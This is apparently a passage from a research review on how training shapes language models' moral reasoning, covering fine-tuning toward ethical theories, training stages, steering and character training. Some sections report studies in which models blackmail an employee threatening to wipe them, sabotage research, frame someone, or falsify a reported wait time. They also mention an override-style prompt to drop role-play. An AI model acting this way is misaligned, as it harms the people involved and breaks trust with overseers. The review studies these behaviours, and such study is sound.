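The utilitarian result is a real change at either value, but the deontological result could be very small. A gap of 0.09 on 50 cases means the model chose the deontological action only four or five more times than the utilitarian one, and a model choosing at random would often show a gap that size.

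The same arithmetic casts doubt on An and Du's explanation for the failure with virtue ethics. They suggest that the model already leaned so far toward virtue ethics that further training was ineffective. But when the theories disagree about a case, any action fits at most two of the three, so the raw shares can't add up to more than 200%. Together with the gaps in the table, this means that the untrained model picked the virtue ethics action in at most about 83% of the test cases, so training had room to raise that share but didn't.

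### How new the test cases were

An and Du's test scenarios differed from the training scenarios but came from the same dataset, in the same format, with answers from the same model. A shortcut that worked on the training cases would probably work on the test cases too. An and Du describe the test as out of distribution, which normally means that the test cases differ in kind from the training cases.

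The order of the options is one possible shortcut. The deontological answer was the first action in 74.7% of the dataset's scenarios, and the utilitarian answer was first in 58.5%. This 16.2-point difference comes entirely from scenarios where the theories disagree, about a quarter of the total. By a rough calculation, a model that always picked the second action in those scenarios would have a raw gap of about 0.64 in favor of utilitarianism without considering the dilemma. That gap is well within the range the reported scores allow. If the prompts kept the dataset's order, the utilitarian model may have learned partly to pick the second option. It may instead have learned to prefer acting over refusing, since in the published example the first option is to refuse to assist in a suicide and the second is to assist. Swapping the options, and rewording some cases so that the utilitarian answer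 is to do nothing, would test both possibilities.

An and Du also chose the best point in each training run by test score. This made little difference to the utilitarian result, because that score peaked at the last of 150 steps. The deontological score peaked at step 75 and then declined, so choosing the peak made that result look better than a fixed stopping point would have.

The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a short training run on 119 cases can change a small model's choices on similar cases without any instruction. The thin-default view predicts this, but the construction view also allows for changed answers on prompts that resemble the training prompts, so a test that distinguishes the two views has to use different prompts. The footbridge case would be a good choice because a strict utilitarian has to push the man, most models refuse, and there is no particular reason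 to expect a different answer from a model that had only learned to answer this dataset.

### Similar words or the same principle

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that the problem comes from how language models learn meaning, not just from one dataset. The models learn meaning from which words appear together, so they treat situations described in similar words as similar. But moral principles often connect situations whose descriptions have no words in common. In the paper's example, human annotators assigned "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" to the same moral foundation, disrespect for authority.

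They first fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to sort situations by moral foundation and, for comparison, to sort sentences by positive or negative sentiment. With 7,500 examples, the model was far more accurate on the moral cases it had trained on than on new ones. When they increased the number of examples from 1,000 to 210,000, accuracy on new sentences kept improving in the sentiment task, but accuracy on new moral cases improved only slightly on one dataset and not at all on the other.

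Liu and colleagues note that the model reached almost 100% accuracy on some of the moral training sets, and infer that task difficulty wasn't the main cause. This isn't conclusive, because a model can memorize labels that follow no consistent pattern. If annotators often disagree about which foundation a situation falls under, training would not bring accuracy on new cases close to 100%.

They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to judge situations and to write rules of thumb for them, such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs." They then compared each model's internal activity on new cases with its activity on a sample of training cases. For 91% to nearly 100% of the test cases, the model was more likely to give the same answer as the training cases it represented as most similar. Training the models to name the moral foundation before answering improved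 their answers, but the training cases they represented as most similar to a new case were mostly no more likely than before to share its foundation.

Liu and colleagues call the mismatch between word meaning and moral meaning the "pragmatic dilemma" and consider it the main obstacle to teaching models moral reasoning. The sentiment task suggests that this conclusion is too strong. In that task, only about half of the closest training cases had the same label as the new case, as chance would produce with two labels, yet the model generalized well. A model can evidently use features that this measure of similarity doesn't capture. All three models were also small, and old by late 2026. Still, if models tend to answer a new case as they would answer the most similar training cases, good results on similar cases in tests like *MoralReason* are weak evidence that a model has learned a principle.

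### Better arguments without better judgment

Fine-tuning can also reward good moral arguments instead of particular answers. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this on a small Gemma 4 model. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from each of five theories, including Kantian deontology and utilitarianism. It then compared every pair within each set of eight, in both orders, and received rewards for the arguments it judged better.

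The model's preferences were reasonable even though it acted as its own judge. In a test on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it agreed with human raters on 78.5% of the pairs where its choice didn't depend on the order of the arguments. The training also worked in one respect, making verdicts less sensitive to the order of the options. On Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios, the share that changed when the options were swapped fell from 14.3% to 6.6%.

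The other tests were less encouraging:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a personal problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

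The model became more decisive, but it was no better at questioning what users told it and slightly worse at interpreting fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise available, the one in the user's message. The increase in how often the model accepted users' framings is small, but a larger Gemma model's scores for the same answers also show an increase, of 4.3 points.

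The training carried over to new cases as a manner of speaking. The model used "must" and "should" more, qualified its claims less, and changed in nearly the same way under all five theories. Kantian vocabulary even became slightly rarer when the prompt asked for Kantian arguments. The training asked the model to argue for all five theories, so this isn't a failed attempt to teach one of them. But it shows that a model's verdicts can become more consistent without the model adopting any particular moral view, so a study can't treat consistency as a sign that the model has adopted one.

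Putting examples in the original model's prompt also made its verdicts consistent, without any training. Four selected examples reduced the share of reversed verdicts to 2.1%, and four random examples reduced it to 4.3%. But the selected examples raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29%, far more than training did. These results come from one small model, with one run of each version of the training.

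### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, provides the clearest evidence that the content of moral training affects how far that training carries over to new cases. It uses fictional tests in which a model has a strong goal and can achieve it by doing something wrong. In one, the model learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail the employee. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

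They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then had Claude write new examples with an added system prompt that encouraged it to think about ethics, and removed that prompt before training. In these examples, the assistant was more likely to discuss its values and obligations instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Because both sets contained only good choices, something else in the answers must explain the better result, and the added reasoning is the most plausible explanation.

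In a third dataset, the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical problem, such as a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced the rate to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of the test-like examples with reasoning. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misbehavior. This is a much better test of generalization than *MoralReason*, because the model was trained to give advice and then tested on its own actions.

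The subject of the conversations wasn't enough on its own to produce the effect. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The rewriting could have improved both the advice and the reasons for it, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasons less well than the earlier one.

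Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents resembled ordinary pretraining text and weren't written for the test. In a separate experiment, similar gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results don't show that a model can learn utilitarianism or deontology in the same way. The constitution isn't a moral theory, and the tests have answers that nearly everyone accepts, since blackmail is normally wrong under both theories. The model may also have had most of the relevant moral knowledge already and learned only to apply it to its own actions. In *MoralReason*, An and Du rewarded the theory's keywords, which a model can insert without reasoning from the theory. The results suggest training instead on a dataset in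 which the model explains to users why a utilitarian or a Kantian would reach a given answer, which might carry over further.

### How often training stays narrow

Successful methods can make moral training in general look more effective than it is. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment in a statement of research plans, not a measured failure rate, but Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, and is well placed to see attempts that didn't work.

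Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it on situations like the tests. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on test-like cases. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. If training attaches good behavior to a character called Claude, the model can lose some of that behavior when a prompt calls up another character. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe.

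Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found better generalization. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long audit conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

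These were the best of many attempts, and the agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks with agreed answers. Someone training a model toward a moral theory has no such answers. Kantians disagree about what Kant's principles require in hard cases, and An and Du had to rely on Claude Sonnet 4's answers about what each theory recommends. A model could therefore apply the theory sensibly to an unfamiliar case and still lose points because its answer differed from Claude's.

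## Which stage of training sets the pattern

A model already has a pattern of moral reasoning before researchers fine-tune it on moral cases, and they disagree about where that pattern comes from. Some trace it to pretraining, others to supervised fine-tuning, and one study points to the particular recipe a company uses for post-training. The studies measured different things, including internal distinctions between kinds of wrongdoing, reasoning biases, opinions on topics such as immigration, and choices under pressure. A model may acquire each of these at a different stage, which would reconcile most but not all of the results.

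### Moral distinctions inside base models

Base models learn from a great deal of human argument about right and wrong, so they could learn to distinguish, say, disloyalty from unfairness. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for such distinctions in seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and in the assistant version of each.

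For each of five moral foundations, the researchers gave a model short descriptions of violations and recorded its internal activity at the last token. They subtracted its average activity on other kinds of violation to get a direction associated with that foundation. They then gave the model Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation, and measured how far the activity for each post lay along the direction. If the model represents loyalty separately, posts about loyalty should lie further along the loyalty direction than material about ordinary social conventions.

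All five foundations passed this test in all seven base models, though some may have passed only narrowly. Yu and colleagues report an AUC above 0.55 in every case. At an AUC of 0.55, a post about loyalty would outscore the comparison material 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also took each measurement at the layer where the separation was largest, which makes weak results look stronger.

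Post-training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others. The separation for care grew by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B, and that for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, all five separations shrank, by 0.09 to 0.34. Yu and colleagues compared both versions of each model at the base model's best layer, so some of the shrinkage may only mean that a distinction moved to another layer.

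Post-training also changed how much the distinctions affected answers. When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's activity along the direction for a moral foundation, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted accordingly. The push had over three times as much effect on the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B as on the base version, but in the Qwen models it had only a quarter to a half as much effect on the assistant versions as on the base versions.

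Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed one small model, OLMo-3 7B, through 25 checkpoints from early pretraining to the end of post-training. The directions that separate moral from neutral text took nearly their final form during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not rotate them further. By contrast, the direction that governs whether the model refuses a harmful request only faintly resembled its closest counterpart in the base model, so post-training must have built most of it. Because both findings come from the same model and similar methods, they are good evidence that a model's moral distinctions and its decisions can form at different stages of training.

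None of this shows which side a model takes. Someone can tell loyalty from fairness perfectly well and still rank them either way.

### Preferences that follow the base model

Christian and colleagues found that when reward models judged answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", those built on Llama favored words such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma favored words such as "love". The base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differed similarly in the probabilities they assigned to such words. Those base models had no post-training, so this is the study's most direct evidence that the difference comes from pretraining.

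They also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma. The gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 preference pairs. But the Llama and Gemma runs started from the chat versions of those models, so differences between Meta's and Google's post-training may account for some of the remaining gap.

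The evidence is weaker for moral words than for "love" and "freedom". A model that values loyalty should rank loyalty words high when asked for the greatest thing and low when asked for the worst thing. Words about care fit this pattern, because Gemma's reward models ranked them higher than Llama's did for the greatest thing and lower for the worst. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the model family that ranked the words higher on one question also ranked them higher on the other. That looks more like a difference in how readily the models produce certain words than a difference in values.

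Itzhak and colleagues tested more directly whether biases come from the base model or the fine-tuning data. Developers had fine-tuned OLMo-7B on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak's team fine-tuned each base model on both datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds.

They scored each bias by comparing two versions of a prompt. To test anchoring, for example, one version asks how much of something to allocate, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, and the 32 scores together form a profile of the model. To see which profiles resemble each other, they grouped the models by base model and then by dataset, and computed a silhouette score for each grouping:

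s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a model's average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means the grouping explains little. Grouping by base model gave an average score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups.

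The base model therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning data, and Itzhak and colleagues found the same in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. But 0.104 is a low score, meaning that profiles from different base models were only about 12% further apart than profiles from the same one. Much of the variation therefore came from neither the base model nor the dataset. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of their pretraining text.

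The biases were also nearly absent before fine-tuning. One of them, belief bias, is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the base versions of OLMo and T5 had belief bias scores of 0.04 and −0.03, which changed to −0.32 and 0.50 after their original fine-tuning. The swapped models mostly kept the direction typical of their base model. So fine-tuning brought out the bias, but the base model largely determined its direction. A before-and-after comparison alone would have made the whole effect look like a result of fine-tuning.

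### Opinions that follow the fine-tuning data

Bhatia and colleagues also fine-tuned several base models on more than one dataset, but they got the opposite result. They used Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each model separately on WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic examples of following instructions. At regular points during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

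For each topic and stance, they computed two numbers:

drift magnitude = average probability of the stance at the end of a training stage − average probability at the start

drift time = steps until the probability is within the margin of error of its peak or low point / total steps in the stage

When Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 3B on WildChat, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points (a drift magnitude of 0.38). The share first came within the margin of error of its peak 9% of the way through training (a drift time of 0.09). With Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 1 point, while the share of supportive answers rose by 15 points.

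The models adopted the stances most common in their training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive, although neither dataset was designed to teach opinions. WildChat made models more neutral across topics, probably because GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides in that data. A model could learn to answer this way without changing the views it would express if pressed, which would also explain why the change came so early in training.

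Later preference optimization on a standard dataset had smaller effects on average. This table shows how much the share of supportive answers changed under three methods. PPO uses reinforcement learning with a reward model, while DPO and SimPO train directly on pairs of answers.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
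| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal change, which is fair for most of the table but not for climate change, where the shift is 0.27. They count a smaller shift, the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration, as evidence that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values.

Shifts could be larger when the paired answers clearly took opposite sides. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B with DPO to prefer supportive answers raised their share by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO did not raise it. PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts. DPO also moved the model only partway when the preferred answers opposed immigration, a position it rarely took before this training. The effect of preference optimization therefore depends on the contrast between the paired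 answers, the method and the model's starting point. *Geometry of Values* (2026) likewise reports that supervised fine-tuning and DPO each reliably changed small models' choices in dilemmas with two options representing competing values.

Similar evidence comes from much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The results were very similar on a range of safety tests, including dilemmas in which a model could make a misaligned choice. The researchers credit pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, because the experiment didn't separate them, and they warn against extending the result to other model families.

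### Patterns that appear after post-training

Other studies compare a base model with its finished version. Cheung and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed strong omission bias, while the base version did not. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) makes the same comparison for the Knobe effect, people's tendency to judge a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one.

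In one of their scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring about its effect on them. The model rates from 0 to 10 how far Bill caused the deaths intentionally. Other scenarios have a good side effect that the person foresees and cares about just as little. Raimondi and colleagues used 40 scenarios of each kind and subtracted the average rating for good side effects from the average for bad ones:

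| Model | Base version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In a separate study of 22 people, the difference was 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues think that base models learn a latent asymmetry from human writing, which fine-tuning amplifies by rewarding consistent judgments. The table gives this little support, because the size of a base model's gap poorly predicts its size after fine-tuning. Gemma 2 2B had no gap as a base model, but after fine-tuning its gap was nearly twice that of Llama 3.1 8B. All three Gemma models ended up with larger gaps than the others. This could be due to what their pretraining has in common or to Google's post-training. Swapping the fine-tuning data between families, as Itzhak and colleagues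 did, could distinguish the two explanations.

Raimondi and colleagues almost completely removed the effect by replacing a fine-tuned model's activity at a single layer with the base model's activity. They conclude that the bias is confined to a few layers. But a layer's activity depends on all the layers before it, so the replacement also undoes the effects of fine-tuning on those earlier layers. The result supports only the weaker claim that the later fine-tuned layers can't produce the effect by themselves.

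*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares a model's moral judgments with its actions. In one scenario, a hospital's average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for three jobs depends on reporting a figure below 30 minutes. The model is asked in one conversation which figure an employee called Dana should enter, and in another it takes Dana's role and enters the figure itself. OLMo-3 7B consistently answered that Dana should enter the true figure, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

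Some of that difference could come from the change of role, or from the fact that the model reasons before it judges but not before it acts. Each scenario therefore has a twin without the temptation, and the measure is:

excess = (P_act − P_judge) − (P_act,twin − P_judge,twin)

where P is the probability that the model puts on the wrong option. On scenarios that OLMo-3 found tempting, the four probabilities were 0.44, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.16, which gives an excess of about 0.05. To compare models, Reblitz-Richardson used 586 scenarios without selecting the tempting ones, and had the models answer with only a letter when judging as well as when acting:

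| Model | Post-training by | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Ai2 | 0.018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta | 0.028 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Ai2 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.008 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | OpenAI | −0.001 |

Only the first two differ reliably from zero, and their excesses are only 2 or 3 percentage points. The most informative comparison is between Meta's model and Tulu 3. Both started from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so something in post-training must account for the difference between them. That difference probably arises early in post-training, because Tulu 3 showed no excess even at the end of supervised fine-tuning, while OLMo-3 already had most of its excess by then. Ai2 made both OLMo-3 and Tulu 3, so which company made a model is an unreliable guide to how it behaves. This is another reason to be careful with Costa and colleagues' inference that post-training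 explains why models from different companies differ in how repeatably they play a character.

Preference optimization still had a separate effect. When nothing was at stake, it made OLMo-3 and Tulu 3 lean slightly further toward the wrong option when acting than when judging, by 0.011 and 0.017 respectively. Samway and colleagues also found that models' reasons and choices changed at this stage.

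### Why base and chat models are hard to compare

*Principled Under Pressure* also tested the base version of OLMo-3 and found an excess of 0.017, almost the same as in the finished model. Reblitz-Richardson does not conclude from this that the excess comes from pretraining, because the two figures come from different prompt formats. A chat model is trained with special markers around each message, which a base model has never learned to use, so researchers have to use plain text to give both models the same prompt.

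Plain text can distort a chat model's answers. With the temptation removed, OLMo-3 seemed more cautious when acting than when judging if the prompt was plain text (a difference of −0.038), but less cautious if the prompt used its usual chat format (+0.055). Someone testing only in plain text would have concluded that post-training made the model more careful in action. The distortion appeared in both of Ai2's models but not in Meta's, so there is no standard correction for it.

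Base models also may not treat a question as something to answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes the challenge as eliciting their abilities reliably. In the Knobe study, the base version of Mistral rated harmful side effects 3.61 on average and helpful ones 3.55. This near-zero gap could mean that the model treated both kinds as equally intentional, or that it produced plausible numbers without using the story much. The same doubt applies to the missing omission bias in base Llama.

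These problems help explain why the studies disagree. Yu and colleagues measured a model's internal activity and Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities of single words, so neither needed a base model to answer a question properly. Both found patterns already present after pretraining. Researchers who compared a base model's answers with a chat model's mostly found that the pattern appeared later. Itzhak and colleagues also relied on answers but traced the pattern to pretraining. They avoided the problem by comparing fine-tuned models with each other.

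### Does each pattern have its own stage?

Pretraining may teach a model moral distinctions and biases, while post-training sets its stated opinions and choices, which would reconcile the studies. The results for OLMo-3 fit this explanation well. The model's ability to separate moral from neutral text formed in pretraining, while post-training built most of the direction behind its refusals.

Biases and opinions also seem to have different origins. Itzhak and colleagues and Bhatia and colleagues each trained more than one base model on more than one dataset, so either study could have found that the base model or the data mattered more. Itzhak and colleagues found that biases mostly followed the base model, while Bhatia and colleagues found that opinions shifted with the data. However, Bhatia and colleagues didn't measure how much models with the same base still resembled each other after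 fine-tuning, so they could have missed some influence of pretraining on opinions.

The reward models are harder to explain this way. Preferring freedom to love as the greatest thing is at least as much an opinion as supporting immigration, yet the reward models kept their base model's preference after training on tens of thousands of preference pairs. A better explanation may be that a pattern lasts until developers train on data that clearly favors something else. Most WildChat examples were neutral, so models became neutral. Standard preference pairs rarely differ in values, so they probably do little to change a preference between freedom and love. Flan and Tulu-2 teach general tasks and conversation, and there is no reason to expect them to correct belief bias. If so, the stage matters mainly because developers use different data at different stages.

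Fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples of unbiased reasoning could distinguish the two explanations. Most of the model's biases should remain if pretraining fixes them in a way it doesn't fix opinions, and they should shrink if the result depends on the fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues didn't run this test. For opinions and choices, the evidence favors the second explanation, since DPO changed opinions when the preference pairs clearly differed in values but hardly changed them with ordinary pairs.

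Even so, the connection between data and behavior isn't always clear. According to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, removing the supervised fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to prevent it. The trait may come from examples that don't obviously show it, or the base model may produce it with little prompting. An and Du suggest that their small Qwen model's lean toward virtue ethics comes from pretraining, but they didn't test this.

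None of these studies tested verdicts on the footbridge case, where models' answers are most consistent. The direct test would apply one post-training recipe to base models that differ only in their pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson plans such an experiment to study the gap between judging and acting. Adding a second recipe would also show the effect of post-training. If safety training causes models to refuse to push the man, whether a model refuses should depend on the recipe. If the refusal comes from human writing about the case, every version should refuse unless its post-training teaches otherwise.

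## How deep a trained change goes and whether it lasts

Even when we know which stage of training sets a model's moral style, we still have to test how hard that style is to change. Some researchers have looked for the smallest internal change that moves a model from one moral theory to another. Others have given a model a new character or value and then tried to remove it by asking the model to drop it or by training the model on something else.

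### How activation steering works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token it processes. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, and the numbers lie further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) describes how steering uses these directions.

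The experiment in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* used the basic method, which is to find a direction by comparing a model's activity on two sets of prompts and then add it while the model runs. Steering can also remove a feature. Researchers then subtract whatever part of the activity h lies along the feature's direction d, which they have scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − d(d·h)

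If h were (3, 4) and d were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

Steering normally leaves the weights unchanged, but researchers can also remove a direction d by editing the weights. They replace each matrix W that writes to the model's activations with W − d(dᵀW), so its output has no component along d.

### Finding where two theories diverge

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) looked for where inside a model utilitarian and deontological reasoning diverge. They used Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Yi 1.5 6B, all small and old by late 2026.

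Each layer of these models has attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, whose units process it. Yuan and colleagues tested how well each head's activity could predict the labels on the ETHICS benchmark's questions about duty and on its questions about utility. Heads that did well on both count as shared. They then picked out the feed-forward units most closely aligned with the first token of "deontology" or "utilitarianism". A layer is a branch point if the two theories share heads there but differ in their units. The method favors one theory by blocking the shared heads' signal to the units aligned only with the other.

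The edit is selective but spans many layers. Llama had shared heads in 25 of its 32 layers, and in an average layer, about a fifth of the units were specific to each theory.

The models then judged 495 summarized Reddit disputes. Each answer gave a verdict, acceptable or unacceptable, followed by one sentence that had to begin "From a" and name one of the two theories. The main measure compares the probabilities of the two names right after that opening:

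U = p(utilitarianism) / (p(utilitarianism) + p(deontology))

These are the averages, as percentages:

| Model | No edit | Deontology blocked | Utilitarianism blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5 | 83.5 | 19.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 80.9 | 61.0 | 15.5 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 58.1 | 89.1 | 15.8 |

Yuan and colleagues describe Vicuna's response to the utilitarian setting as milder, but blocking deontology made Vicuna less likely to name utilitarianism, the opposite of the intended effect.

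### Setting a balance between theories

Yuan and colleagues also tried to set the balance precisely. From the activity they recorded under each kind of blocking, they computed a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d. At each token, they made the smallest change to the activity that satisfies

(d − u)·h′ = ln(w_D / w_U)

where w_D and w_U are the requested weights for the two theories. For a utilitarian weight of 80%, the right-hand side is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. For comparison, they also tried a prompt that simply stated the weights. The table shows the average of U, as a percentage, for six of the 11 settings:

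| Requested utilitarian weight | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, steering | 98.8 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 40.7 | 16.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama, prompt | 100.0 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna, steering | 99.9 | 93.7 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 15.7 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna, prompt | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 75.4 | 22.5 | 0.0 |

Over all 11 settings, steering missed the requested weight by an average of 2.2 points in Llama and 4.7 in Vicuna, while the prompt missed by 15.1 and 17.4. The comparison somewhat favors steering, though, because the prompt also included an instruction to break close cases in favor of the theory with more weight. A model that followed this instruction would name that theory more often than its weight called for, as Llama did. At weights of 0 and 100 the prompt worked almost perfectly, so on this measure a developer who wants only one theory would gain little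 from steering.

### What steering shows about verdicts

Yuan and colleagues don't report whether steering changed any verdicts, although the models gave one for every dispute. The models gave the verdict before naming a theory, so the name could easily change while the verdict stayed the same. The method also selects units by their alignment with a theory's name and then measures how likely the model is to produce that name. This is somewhat circular, and steering could be changing little more than the name the model produces.

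People read 100 of the sentences from Llama and 100 from Vicuna, and found that the reasoning matched the named theory in 81% of Llama's and 85% of Vicuna's. This is weak support, since a model that has just written "From a utilitarian perspective" will probably continue with utilitarian reasoning, whatever led it to choose the word "utilitarian".

In a better check, Llama had to answer A or B to say which principle should take priority in general: never violating rights or maximizing welfare. It chose welfare in 88% of runs when the utilitarian weight was 80%, and in 13% when the weight was 20%. Steering therefore affects more than which theory Llama names. But this was one abstract question, and the principles a model endorses poorly predict its choices in particular cases. Comparing the verdicts on the 495 disputes with and without steering would be a much better test.

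Yuan and colleagues' measure may also explain an apparent conflict with Xu and Sun, who could not use steering to raise one theory's score while lowering the other's. Xu and Sun scored each theory separately, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured a share, so any gain for one theory was automatically a loss for the other.

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) found that a single internal direction gave a model about 83% of the robustness against harmful role-play instructions that moral training would have given it. This suggests that small internal changes can reproduce much of the effect of such training.

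### Asking a model to drop its character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared system prompts, steering and training as ways to give a model a character. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a poetic one, one devoted to human flourishing and one that secretly gives harmful advice.

Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model answered questions with these statements in its system prompt, and preference optimization trained a smaller model to favor those answers over its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, which the researchers used for supervised fine-tuning.

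One study tested whether a character would last by giving the models 500 prompts with added instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then tried to identify the character from each answer. Models given the character through a system prompt often dropped it and sounded like an ordinary assistant. Steering was much more robust than prompting in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Training was the most robust method on average, and the full training was more robust than preference optimization alone.

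In another test, the original model answered first and the trained model took over when the user asked for more, so the earlier reply could have pulled the trained model out of character. After the full training, the classifier's F1 scores were 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. After preference optimization alone, they were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, respectively.

These results show that training changed the models' default, but not that the change is hard to remove. If a model's system prompt assigns it a character and it drops that character when the user tells it to, it is just following the newer instruction. A trained model has no assigned role to drop, so when told to be itself, it may well respond as the trained character.

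The classifier may also have relied mostly on tone. In one published example, five trained versions of Llama all decline to help a user buy steroids, one of them sarcastically and another with a metaphor about rivers. Maiya and colleagues write that the training changes manner more than content, and they didn't test moral dilemmas.

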